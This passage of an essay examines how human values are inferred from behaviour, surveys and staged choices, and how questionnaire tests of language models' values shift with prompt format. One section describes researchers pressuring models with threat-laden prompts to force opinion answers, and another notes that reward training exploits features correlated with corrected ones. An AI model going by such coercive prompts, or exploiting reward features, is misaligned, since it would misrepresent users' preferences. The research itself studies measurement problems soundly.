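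In follow-up experiments, the average rose only to 0.33 when the researchers instructed the models to go by the underlying value, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25. The models' written reasoning often focused on the surface features. Yet models did well when the researchers told them which value each option represented, so their main difficulty seems to be recognising a value from examples. People who were told which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice in 91 per cent of 200 trials. They didn't have to work out the value from examples, so this result isn't a human baseline for the main test.

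### Wants and mistakes

A developer who has enough conflicting pairs can learn that length drives her raters' choices, but she still has to work out whether they want long replies or mistake length for care. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour alone can settle such questions.

Let π be a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and let R be her reward function, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns R into π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all her biases, habits and mistakes. We observe π and want to know R. But any policy is compatible with any reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces that policy regardless of what the person wants. Observing π therefore doesn't determine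 R, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't determine the first number.

Suppose a daughter goes to her father's house every evening. Three explanations predict exactly the same visits: she wants to be there and acts sensibly on that desire, she wants nothing and goes by rote, or she wants to stay away but always does the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, doesn't help identify what the person wants. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones contain hardly anything else. Reversing both the wants and the planner turns a sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd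 ones, because it has to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the sensible explanation is longer as a conjecture, but simplicity fails as a guide even without it, because the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one.

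The result assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in any possible experiment, so further experiments on behaviour can't remove the problem. The thousand comparisons were different because the developer could go and collect the kind of pair that was missing.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Only one unlikely hand could beat Alice's, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She stays in. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want the exact opposite, to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his manner, that he has the better cards. In practice we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we would then be relying on many assumptions about how people behave.

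Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People read one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. In the second study, some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

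Every method of learning values makes some assumption of this kind. Irving and Askell assume that the right standard is the answer a person would give after full reflection. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people pick the better reply more often than not and that their errors are random. If raters mistake length for care, their errors will consistently favor longer replies, and the reward model will learn length as a value.

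Talking to people doesn't escape the theorem, because speech is behaviour too. If the daughter says "I'd rather be at home, but I can't bear him eating alone", a sceptic can treat the sentence as more behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against adopting people's judgements of their own rationality, since these can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But most people would accept that a remark made freely, to someone with no stake in the answer, is some evidence of what the speaker wants. This assumption is weaker than treating every click as a preference, and it lets the daughter distinguish what she does from what she would choose. Some guesses about what she wants can still be better than others, but the theorem shows that ranking them requires something besides her behaviour.

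### An experiment's result in another place

Suppose the developer has settled on her assumptions and run the evenly crossed experiment, in which the longer reply won 80 per cent of the time. She now wants to apply that figure to her users. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright explain in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that randomisation guarantees only an unbiased estimate of the average effect among the people who took part. Even within the trial, it balances other influences only on average over many imagined repetitions, so in a single trial chance may put most of the careful readers in one group.

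A cause usually needs other conditions, called support factors, to produce its effect. For example, a television left on can burn down a house if the wiring is faulty and something flammable is nearby. The average effect of a treatment therefore depends on how common its support factors are, and they may be more or less common elsewhere.

Suppose longer replies win 90 per cent of the time when the question is practical and 50 per cent when it is emotional. If three-quarters of the questions in an experiment were practical, longer replies would win 80 per cent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5). If only a quarter of real users' questions are practical, longer replies would win 60 per cent of the time in real use, even though the experiment was sound and nobody's preferences changed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's measure of a feature's average effect has the same limitation, because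 the result depends on the mix of other features the analyst chooses to average over.

Deaton and Cartwright's main example is cash payments to families who send their children to school. Of 29 estimates from various countries, all but four showed the expected improvement in attendance, but the estimates ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points. The payments work in many places because parents like money, don't much object to schooling, and have a staffed school within reach. They will fail where there is no school. Repeating a trial can't replace knowing these reasons. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that learns to expect food every time the farmer appears, until the morning he wrings its neck. Deaton and Cartwright add that a randomised trial would also have led the chicken to conclude that the farmer's appearance brings food.

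None of this favours passive collection, since most non-experimental findings have the same difficulty, according to Deaton and Cartwright. A chatbot's logs at least come from the setting where the developer will use the results. But Frauen and colleagues note that users, tasks and models keep changing in response to one another, so last year's logs come from a slightly different setting. With either kind of data, the developer needs to know why people prefer longer replies, and which people do.

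### Finding out what to vary

Assigning replies to raters at random spreads differences between raters roughly evenly, barring bad luck. This works for differences the experimenter knows about, such as who skims and who reads carefully, and for ones she has never thought of. But if every reply that honours the wish also does something else, random assignment can't separate the two. She can separate them only by writing new replies, and to do that she has to know what the other thing is.

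Correcting a reward model for the features a developer already knows about may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers correct for a single feature, training tends to exploit others that are correlated with it. Developers who start by correcting for length therefore have to correct for other features too, and someone has to identify them.

Open accounts help here. Like Arzberger and colleagues, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want raters to explain their choices briefly. Those explanations can be wrong. A rater who skims may write that she chose a reply because it respected the user's wish, when she chose it because it was long. The developer can detect this by looking at the conflicting pairs. Such explanations are poor measurements, but they can still be useful suggestions even if they are inaccurate on average and few raters mention any given feature. If one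 rater in 20 would mention a feature, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 50 raters will.

Suppose a few raters write that they liked a reply because it "finally asked something of the brother". The developer then finds that most replies that let the daughter keep her job do so by giving her brother some of the work. Raters may have been rewarding fairness between the two children, not respect for what the daughter wants. Reply length doesn't explain this, and the developer's data had no column for the brother. To separate the two values, the developer can write some replies in which the daughter keeps her job because the family hires a carer, and others in which the daughter gives up her job even though her brother comes home.

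## Whether closed questions and staged choices capture what people value

A survey's list of answers can leave out something that matters to a person, just as a dataset can. Survey researchers measure how a list affects people's answers with split-ballot experiments, which give random parts of a sample different forms of the same question. The groups are alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the form of the question.

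### One question with and without a list

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published some of the best-known of these experiments in 1979, and Kalton and Schuman (1982) give the figures in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. One group picked the job feature they would most prefer from a card listing five. The other group answered the same question without the card, and the researchers then sorted their answers into categories.

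| Most preferred in a job | Picked from the card | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (coded as "stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% (coded as "opportunity for promotion") |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
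| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

When people answered in their own words, nearly 60 per cent of their answers fell outside the five categories on the card, but only 1 per cent of the people who saw the card gave an answer that wasn't on it. So a researcher who had run only the closed version would have thought her list was almost complete.

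The card may have been badly written, so Schuman and Presser drew up a new list from the answers people had volunteered and ran the comparison twice more. The new list still covered only 58 per cent of the open answers, and the open and closed forms still gave different figures for the five categories they shared.

Other questions produce larger gaps between closed and open answers. When Schuman and Presser asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5 per cent picked "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6 per cent gave that answer unprompted. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked for the most important problem facing the United States and deliberately listed four that people rarely mention, such as the quality of public schools. They told respondents that they could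 name a different problem, but 60 per cent chose one of the four. In the open version, about 2 per cent mentioned any of them.

Even a sensible list of options changes how people answer. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58 per cent chose it, but only 35 per cent named it when they had to think of an issue themselves. Voters given the list could also name an issue that wasn't on it, so that freedom evidently has little effect once people have seen a list.

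### Missing answers or forgotten ones

One explanation is that people take the listed options as what the researcher wants to hear about and pick the nearest one, so answers missing from the list go unreported. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, cites the job experiment in its section on wiki surveys, along with a prominent survey researcher's description of closed questions as "putting words in people's mouths". The figures for accomplishment fit this explanation quite well. If everyone who would have volunteered "satisfaction" or "pleasant work" had settled for "accomplishment", that option would have drawn up to 53.7 per cent (21.3 + 17.0 + 15.4), not far from the 59.1 per cent it got.

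The rival explanation is that open questions record only what comes to mind first. Hardly anyone mentions promotion unprompted, but one person in six picks it when it is listed on a card, perhaps because the card reminds them of something they do care about. News coverage can also affect what comes to mind. Around 2008 and 2009, American news media covered the economy far more than the environment, which may be partly why so many people named the economy as the country's most important problem.

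We can't tell which explanation is right from the percentages alone. Suppose 61.5 per cent of people think independent thought matters most for children, but only about one in 13 of them thinks of it without help. The open question would then yield 4.6 per cent. It would yield the same figure if only 4.6 per cent of people held that view and the others who chose it from the list did so because it sounded good. This is the same identifiability problem as before, but with memory rather than reply length.

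Kalton and Schuman point out that a survey question about income has a true answer that someone could, at least in theory, find in another record, whereas a question about opinions does not. A split-ballot experiment can therefore show that answers depend on the form of the question, but usually not which form is better. Researchers are left to check whether the answers relate to other facts about people as a theory predicts, and a failed prediction may mean only that the theory is wrong.

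Schuman and Presser found that group differences in values sometimes depended on whether the question was closed or open. On the first card, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such pattern. In the later experiments, people with more education were less likely to pick job security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear pattern. Schuman and Presser also present indirect evidence that a well-made closed question is sometimes more valid than an open one, both for classifying people and for relating their answers to other variables. This evidence counts against assuming that people's own words are always closer to what they think.

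John Geer tested two common doubts about open questions. The first is that they measure how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everybody answers them, and that the few who don't seem uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions. The second is that people mention trivial things that happen to be on their minds. In an experiment reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), he found that, on balance, open answers do reflect people's important concerns. But an answer that reflects one important concern can still omit several others.

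In polling by KFF, a health policy organisation, reported in *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, 58 per cent of Republican likely voters rated the deficit "extremely important" to their vote when it appeared on a list, but only 12 per cent named it as their top issue unprompted. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a voter can rate ten issues extremely important but can name only one as the top issue. When asked without a list, one in ten older voters named Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, compared with 1 per cent of younger voters. This suggests that what comes to mind first depends partly on what people have at stake.

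Open questions may therefore be the right ones for some purposes. In *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* (2022), the economists Beatrice Ferrario and Stefanie Stantcheva used open questions about income and estate taxes to find out what people consider before a researcher has suggested anything. Ma, Cao and colleagues cite this work in *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) as evidence that open questions can draw out "first-order" thinking without priming people with preset answers. A developer who wants to know what the daughter will be worrying about when she opens the chatbot needs that kind of evidence. But to find out whether the daughter would mind the chatbot mentioning her brother, the developer should ask her directly, because she may never think to bring it up.

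The reasons people give also depend on when researchers ask. The German Longitudinal Election Study asked one sample before the 2013 election why they didn't plan to vote, and another sample afterwards why they hadn't voted. The complaint that parties are self-serving made up 30.4 per cent of the reasons beforehand and 10.5 per cent afterwards, while circumstances such as illness or lack of time rose from 10.0 to 26.5 per cent. Researchers compared these reasons with the same people's answers to four closed questions on related subjects. The reasons given before the election were related as expected to the answers to only one of the four questions, while those given afterwards were related as expected to all four. This suggests that people explain what they have done more reliably than what they intend to do. A daughter asked whether she *would* give up her job is, like the first sample,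 explaining something she hasn't yet done.

### Comparing yourself with your neighbours

Developers who sell one chatbot in many countries often want to compare values between those countries. Kaiping Peng, Richard Nisbett and Nancy Wong tested ways of making such comparisons in *Validity Problems Comparing Values Across Cultures and Possible Solutions* (1997). They collected Chinese and American answers in several formats, including rankings of values, ratings of values, and scenarios that asked people how they would behave. They then checked the differences between the two groups against the judgement of experts on both cultures. The differences found with rankings and ratings did not match what the experts expected, while those found with scenarios came much closer.

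Answers to closed questions can misrepresent what people value, partly because people judge themselves against those around them. Suppose adult children in one town spend an average of four evenings a week with an ailing parent, and those in another spend two. A survey asks everyone to rate "I do a lot for my parents" from 1 to 7. A daughter who goes three evenings a week would give herself a low rating in the first town, where her neighbours do more, and a high rating in the second, where they do less.

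Suppose people compare themselves partly with the local average, with weight w, and partly with some standard that everyone shares, with weight 1 − w. If each extra evening beyond that mixed standard adds one point to the rating, the difference between the towns' average ratings is

(1 − w) × (true difference in evenings).

If w is zero, the survey shows the full two-point difference. If w is 0.75, it shows half a point, and if w is 1, meaning people compare themselves only with their neighbours, it shows no difference. Translating the questionnaire more carefully wouldn't restore the difference.

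*What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* calls this the reference-group effect and tests it. (A Likert scale is a row of options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) Cultural experts agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning roughly that they give the group more weight relative to the individual, but ratings of traits and attitudes did not show this difference. The expected difference grew when the researchers manipulated whom people compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds living in one country also differed more than people in different countries did. The formula predicts this, because people in the same country have more neighbours in common, so the comparison group cancels out.

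All of this depends on the experts being right. The psychologists Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka have argued for two decades that the data don't support the common view of Japanese people as more collectivistic than Americans, and that reference-group effects don't explain this lack of support. If they are correct, the experts may have been repeating a stereotype, and a format that agrees with them may only be good at reproducing it. The third test just described is harder to dismiss because it compares two sets of ratings with each other. Peng and his colleagues judged closed questions against the knowledge of people who know a culture well, which is roughly what an ethnographer spends years acquiring.

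A scenario reduces the problem by replacing a relative phrase such as "a lot", which means different things in the two towns, with a concrete one such as "three evenings a week". The World Values Survey item on children's duty to care for an ill parent isn't a self-rating, so the effect may be weaker there. But "agree strongly" is still a matter of degree, and a German respondent presumably judges the strength of her own feeling against that of other Germans.

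### Choices with something at stake

Economists and psychologists often distrust what people say about their values and prefer to watch them choose. A staged choice lets the researcher control the conditions and usually the possible answers, and it can put real money or real harm at stake. A researcher can check whether behaviour in a staged choice resembles behaviour outside it, provided she observes the same people in both.

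In *Collective Action in Action* (2008), Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking compared what Tsimane people gave in several economic games with what the same people did in daily life, such as sharing food, visiting others, brewing and serving beer, joining in communal work and contributing to a feast. The Tsimane forage and farm in lowland Bolivia and were one of the 15 societies in the cross-cultural ultimatum games. Generosity in the games did not robustly correlate with any of the daily behaviors. Gurven and Winking concluded that the payoffs and the social setting may predict cooperation better than a stable trait of generosity. They wanted researchers to make future games less anonymous and to measure people repeatedly.

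An experimenter can object that a single noisy measurement would be expected to produce a weak correlation. A person's generosity in a game may vary from day to day, and a fieldworker's record of her sharing may be imperfect. The observed correlation then equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.4 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.22, and a researcher would need around 160 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Small villages don't have that many adults. So the Tsimane results can't rule out a modest link, though they do count against using one game to tell generous people from selfish ones.

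Another objection is that the games were never meant to match daily sharing. A Tsimane woman who serves beer to her neighbours will drink theirs next month, and they will gossip if she doesn't serve any. Anonymous games deliberately remove both considerations. An economist could say that this isolates her real concern for others, whereas an anthropologist would probably answer that repayment and reputation are a large part of what generosity means in a village. The daughter's evenings with her father raise the same question. If she would spend fewer evenings with him when nobody would know, it isn't obvious that the smaller number shows her values better.

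In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets gave participants a moral dilemma with apparently real victims. Each participant saw two cages, one with a single mouse and one with five. The five would soon receive a painful electric shock, they were told, unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that. A separate group only read about the situation and said what they would do. Of those who faced the mice, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who read about it said they would.

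Bostyn and his colleagues had also given participants written trolley-style dilemmas. The answers did not predict whether participants pressed the button for the real mice, though they did predict some of what participants thought and felt about the decision. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

Critics replied in the same journal the next year. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt noted that answers to the written dilemmas had predicted choices in the imagined version but not in the real one, yet the difference between the two predictions was not statistically significant. Finding an effect in one group and none in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argued that researchers designed trolley dilemmas to study how people think about moral conflicts, and that the dilemmas are less suited to forecasting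 behaviour. They also pointed to other studies in which answers to dilemmas were associated with real behaviour.

These objections weaken the claim about prediction but don't affect the gap between 84 and 66 per cent. That gap comes from a study of mice, though, and a laboratory that offers people a button has in a way given them permission to press it. The gap also doesn't show which group expressed its values better. Those who imagined the scene may have had time to consider whether they wanted to cause an animal pain, while those in the room had to decide within seconds. Irving and Askell's standard, the answer after unlimited reflection, might even favour the hypothetical version. But a developer shouldn't assume that because two-thirds of people say they would do something, two-thirds actually would.

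### What people ask of an AI

Preference training for chatbots relies on a closed question, the choice between reply A and reply B. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale studied what people ask for when they can answer in their own words. They analysed answers from PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers imagined instructing an AI how to behave and wrote two to five sentences. According to the paper, the respondents came from 75 countries, but only one of these was in Africa.

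One researcher coded every answer with a list of values adapted from an existing framework. She found a request for truthfulness in 49 per cent of them. Friendliness and care came next at 23 per cent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each.

Most people who wanted truthfulness wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who elaborated wanted different things. Some asked the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group wanted claims that had passed a process such as peer review. Many asked it to admit when it didn't know. Some wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness", which could mean contradicting the experts others wanted it to follow. A closed survey would record all these people as wanting the truth, but a chatbot answering a question about vaccines can't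 satisfy them all. Political surveys have the same problem. When researchers asked people what "left" and "right" meant to them, the answers varied systematically with where people placed themselves on the left–right scale.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people held each view of truth, so the size of the disagreement is unknown. Several of the views are compatible, since a single reply can cite its sources, present two sides and express doubt. Their study does show that people use the word "truth" for some demands that conflict.

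People openly disagreed about other features. About 15 per cent mentioned how human the AI should seem. Of those, 57 per cent wanted it to seem more human and 33 per cent did not. Guardrails, the limits on what a model will discuss or do, came up in 11 per cent of answers. Of those answers, 65 per cent favoured guardrails and 23 per cent opposed them, some calling them censorship.

The coding is only moderately reliable. A second person coded a tenth of the answers, and the agreement between the two coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so these coders reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The kappa is an average over all the categories, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of a few of them, notably friendliness and customisation. "Honest" also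 had its own category, with 9 per cent, so the 49 per cent for truthfulness depends on where the coder drew the line between the two.

The answers also show how much an open question can miss. They averaged 40 words, in a survey of about 20 questions that took most people around 13 minutes, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" preferences. Nobody asked for a forgiving AI. Only one of the 1,500 people mentioned honouring elders, whereas nearly half of the Germans in the World Values Survey agreed that children have a duty to care for an ill parent. Presumably people who feel that duty strongly don't think of it when someone asks how software should behave. If the developer of the daughter's chatbot had relied on PRISM, she might have concluded that users don't care about respect for fathers.

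### "Unless I ask you to"

Many of the instructions came with conditions. One respondent wrote that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Others banned abusive language except on request, or wanted different behaviour for children. Respondents were invited to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so the study is good evidence that people can easily state conditions when asked, but weak evidence of how often they would add them unprompted.

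Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that comparisons of two replies cannot capture such distinctions. That is true of any single comparison, because choosing the plainer reply doesn't show that the respondent would have chosen differently had the user asked for a warmer one. It's less clearly true of a large set of comparisons. A reward model scores a reply together with the message it answers, so it can learn to favour a human tone after messages that request one and a neutral tone after others, as long as the data include both kinds of message. This requirement is the positivity condition from the previous section, and meeting it takes more data as the number of conditions grows. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, and the developer needs comparisons in every combination where the preference might change, whereas a respondent can state the exception in one sentence.

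Some conditions don't appear in the message. If a respondent wants the AI to behave differently with children, but nothing in the conversation reveals the user's age, the reward model can't tell when that preference applies. Absolute rules are also hard to infer from comparisons. A thousand comparisons in which people reject illegal advice show that they dislike it, but not whether they have a strong dislike that a sufficiently helpful reply could outweigh or a rule with no exceptions.

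Comparisons also fail when people can't tell what they are choosing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM's respondents had with language models. Twelve of the models' responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but these users chose against accuracy, the value respondents most often asked for, probably without knowing it. Respondents' written instructions are the better guide here, because someone who picks a wrong date that sounds right hasn't shown a preference for wrong dates.

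### What a better questionnaire could repair

Many faults of closed questions have known remedies. Some people agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group the statement that social conditions are more to blame. In the first group 59.6 per cent agreed, and in the second 43.2 per cent disagreed. The two figures should have been equal if wording made no difference. If the habit of agreeing raised the first figure as much as it lowered the second, the true share blaming individuals would be about 51 per cent. The usual remedy is to make people choose between the two statements. The World Values Survey item on ill parents uses a single statement to agree or disagree with, so its results may overstate support for the duty.

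Some people also choose an answer when they have no opinion. In the experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, 30 per cent of respondents took a side on proposed laws that almost none of them could have heard of, and offering "no opinion" as an answer cut this to 10 per cent or less. Adding a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. A survey on family duty could replace the middle option with two, "I don't mind either way" and "it depends", to separate people who are indifferent from people like the daughter.

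Once a developer knows that "truthful" has several meanings, she can list them and ask respondents which is closest to theirs. She can offer "only if I ask for it" alongside "always" and "never", and replace a vague scale with a described situation so that people don't rate themselves against their neighbours. She can make these changes without new fieldwork each time. A closed survey can then reach thousands of people and remind them of things they would have forgotten to write.

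But somebody had to discover the meanings and the exceptions first. A list gives little sign of what is missing from it, as shown by the 1 per cent of people who gave an answer that wasn't on the job card. Schuman and Presser looked hard for evidence that open questions are superior and didn't find strong support. Yet a book review published by Rosenfeld Media quotes their warning that eliminating open questions altogether "would be a serious mistake". In 1966 Schuman had suggested an inexpensive safeguard, following some closed questions with an open one for a random sample of the respondents. The daughter might then explain that she ticked "strongly disagree" because her father would hate to be looked after. Another option is a wiki survey, which lets respondents add answers for later respondents to judge.

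Better wording can't close the gap between what people say and what they do. Even a perfectly worded question about the mice would have gone to people who had no mice in front of them, and one about an ailing father mostly reaches people whose fathers are well. Better wording also can't settle a conflict that the survey has measured correctly. If one user wants expert consensus and another wants what the experts won't say, a clearer question will only make the disagreement plainer. And some respondents have no settled answer to report in any format, because their families are still working out who owes what.

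## Whether test answers show what values a model acts on

Researchers also give questionnaires to AI models, partly because human answers to the same questions are already available for comparison. In 2023 and early 2024 they often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale.

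Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 papers that used the Political Compass Test on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the test's four answers. Real users seldom ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so the team removed or varied these constraints to see whether the answers changed. The team tested up to ten models, all of which have since been replaced.

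Without an instruction to choose, the most compliant model picked one of the four answers only 76 per cent of the time, and three of the four GPT models never did. The researchers read 100 of the replies that the test couldn't score and found that the model stressed it could not express an opinion in 95 of them and argued both sides in 63. They then tried stronger demands, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model always complied, while the two versions of GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but mostly stopped giving valid answers when the researchers added threats.

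Small changes in wording also shifted the results of the two most compliant models. GPT-3.5 scored further left and more libertarian when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion than when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the propositions. The gap was larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

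Finally, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition, again telling them to take a clear side. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and it matched human readers almost perfectly on a sample of 200. In its texts, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in multiple-choice form, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

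Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, so the models may simply agree more readily when they pick from a list. Their written texts don't necessarily reflect their politics more accurately, since GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 of the 62 propositions depending on how the task was worded, and Mistral did so on 10. Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should test models in settings that resemble their intended use and make claims only about the settings they tested.

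### Small changes in the test

Newer models also gave unstable answers when researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for the number of an answer instead of its wording. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference between countries' answers (one standard deviation) was 0.114. Each step on a four-option question is a third of the scale, so if a model moves one step in the same direction on a third of the questions, its average answer shifts by 0.11. The models often shifted by more than 0.114. If a researcher finds that a model answers more like Japan than like Brazil, the way she laid out the options could therefore explain the result.

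Even when told which country's people to imitate, the models gave answers that were, on average, about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With prompts that software had optimised for the task, their answers were still almost twice as far.

Direct questions may be a poor way to measure a model's values, so Khan's team also tried an indirect method. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models said which letters they preferred. The researchers tested four changes to the method on each of six cultural dimensions, and the change made a statistically significant difference in 14 of the 24 combinations. The two largest effects came from asking for reasons before the rating. However, one change was less trivial than the researchers supposed, because it asked the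 model to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, who could reasonably want different things from a letter.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale without a neutral answer. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o picked it every time for all pairs of 11 countries.

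The neutral answers show that the forced choices were not a stable ranking of lives, but they don't show that the model would treat people equally in practice. A developer may have trained it to say that all lives matter equally, but it would still have to put one person first if someone used it to sort a waiting list. A chatbot that ticks "no preference" between sons and daughters as carers might still suggest more often that the daughter give up her job. To test this, a developer has to give the chatbot cases that require a recommendation and check whether its advice changes when the son and daughter swap places.

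### Stable rankings with shifting scores

The benchmark *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, September 2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options and no correct answer. Half the scenarios set obedience against emancipation, meaning personal autonomy and equality, and the other half set sacred values against secular ones. A model's score is the share of its choices on the emancipative or secular side.

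The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and put the model in one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, or judging what somebody else did. The team also ran 11 of the models in Russian, and at a second "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They ranked the models under each condition and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, a statistic that equals 1 when all the rankings agree and averages 1 divided by the number of rankings when they are random.

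| What the researchers varied | Rankings compared | W expected by chance | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All of these are well above chance, but the agreement is mostly at the top and bottom of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second on both axes in every role, whereas T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis.

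The scores themselves were much less stable than the rankings. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57 per cent of the time when acting as an agent. Some models hardly changed between roles, while one shifted by half the scale on the sacred–secular axis. This matters for a developer whose product books carers or moves money. A test that asks the model to judge other people may overstate how far it will follow the same values in its own actions. (The agent's actions here were also hypothetical, since the model only picked an option.)

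A design flaw makes the stable rankings hard to interpret. Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify the emancipative or secular option in 141 items, and it was the second option in 129 of them. They kept the order fixed, so a model that tended to pick the second option would score high in every role, theme and language, and its rank would look very stable. Their pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the surviving records don't include the pilot's size or the models it used. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped.

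The new benchmark also used a single prompt template. It doesn't contradict Röttger's and Khan's teams, who had found instability mainly by changing the wording, the layout and the form of the answer. The results do conflict on reasoning. Five models given time to reason kept the same choice in 90 to 97 per cent of cases, whereas the answers of the models Khan's team tested shifted a lot when the models had to explain themselves first. The newer models may be more consistent, or answers may shift less when models choose between two concrete options than when they use a rating scale.

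### Consistent by one count and not by another

Didenko and colleagues also review earlier research on forced choice, and the findings conflict. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for the order and labels of the options and found that models' survey answers became close to random. Kabir and colleagues found stronger signs of cultural alignment when models could answer freely. Moore and colleagues found that models were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. A 2026 study called STONIC compared how each model ranked ten basic values in a questionnaire and in free text. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.04, which is almost no relationship.

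Some of this disagreement is about what to count. GPT-3.5 reversed itself on 19 of 62 propositions in the 2024 study, which one researcher could call unstable and another fairly consistent. Averages can also hide reversals. If a model becomes stricter about one family duty and more lenient about another when the format changes, its average score for family duty may stay the same. An average may be enough for someone comparing 20 models, but a developer can learn little from it about what the chatbot will say to the widower's daughter.

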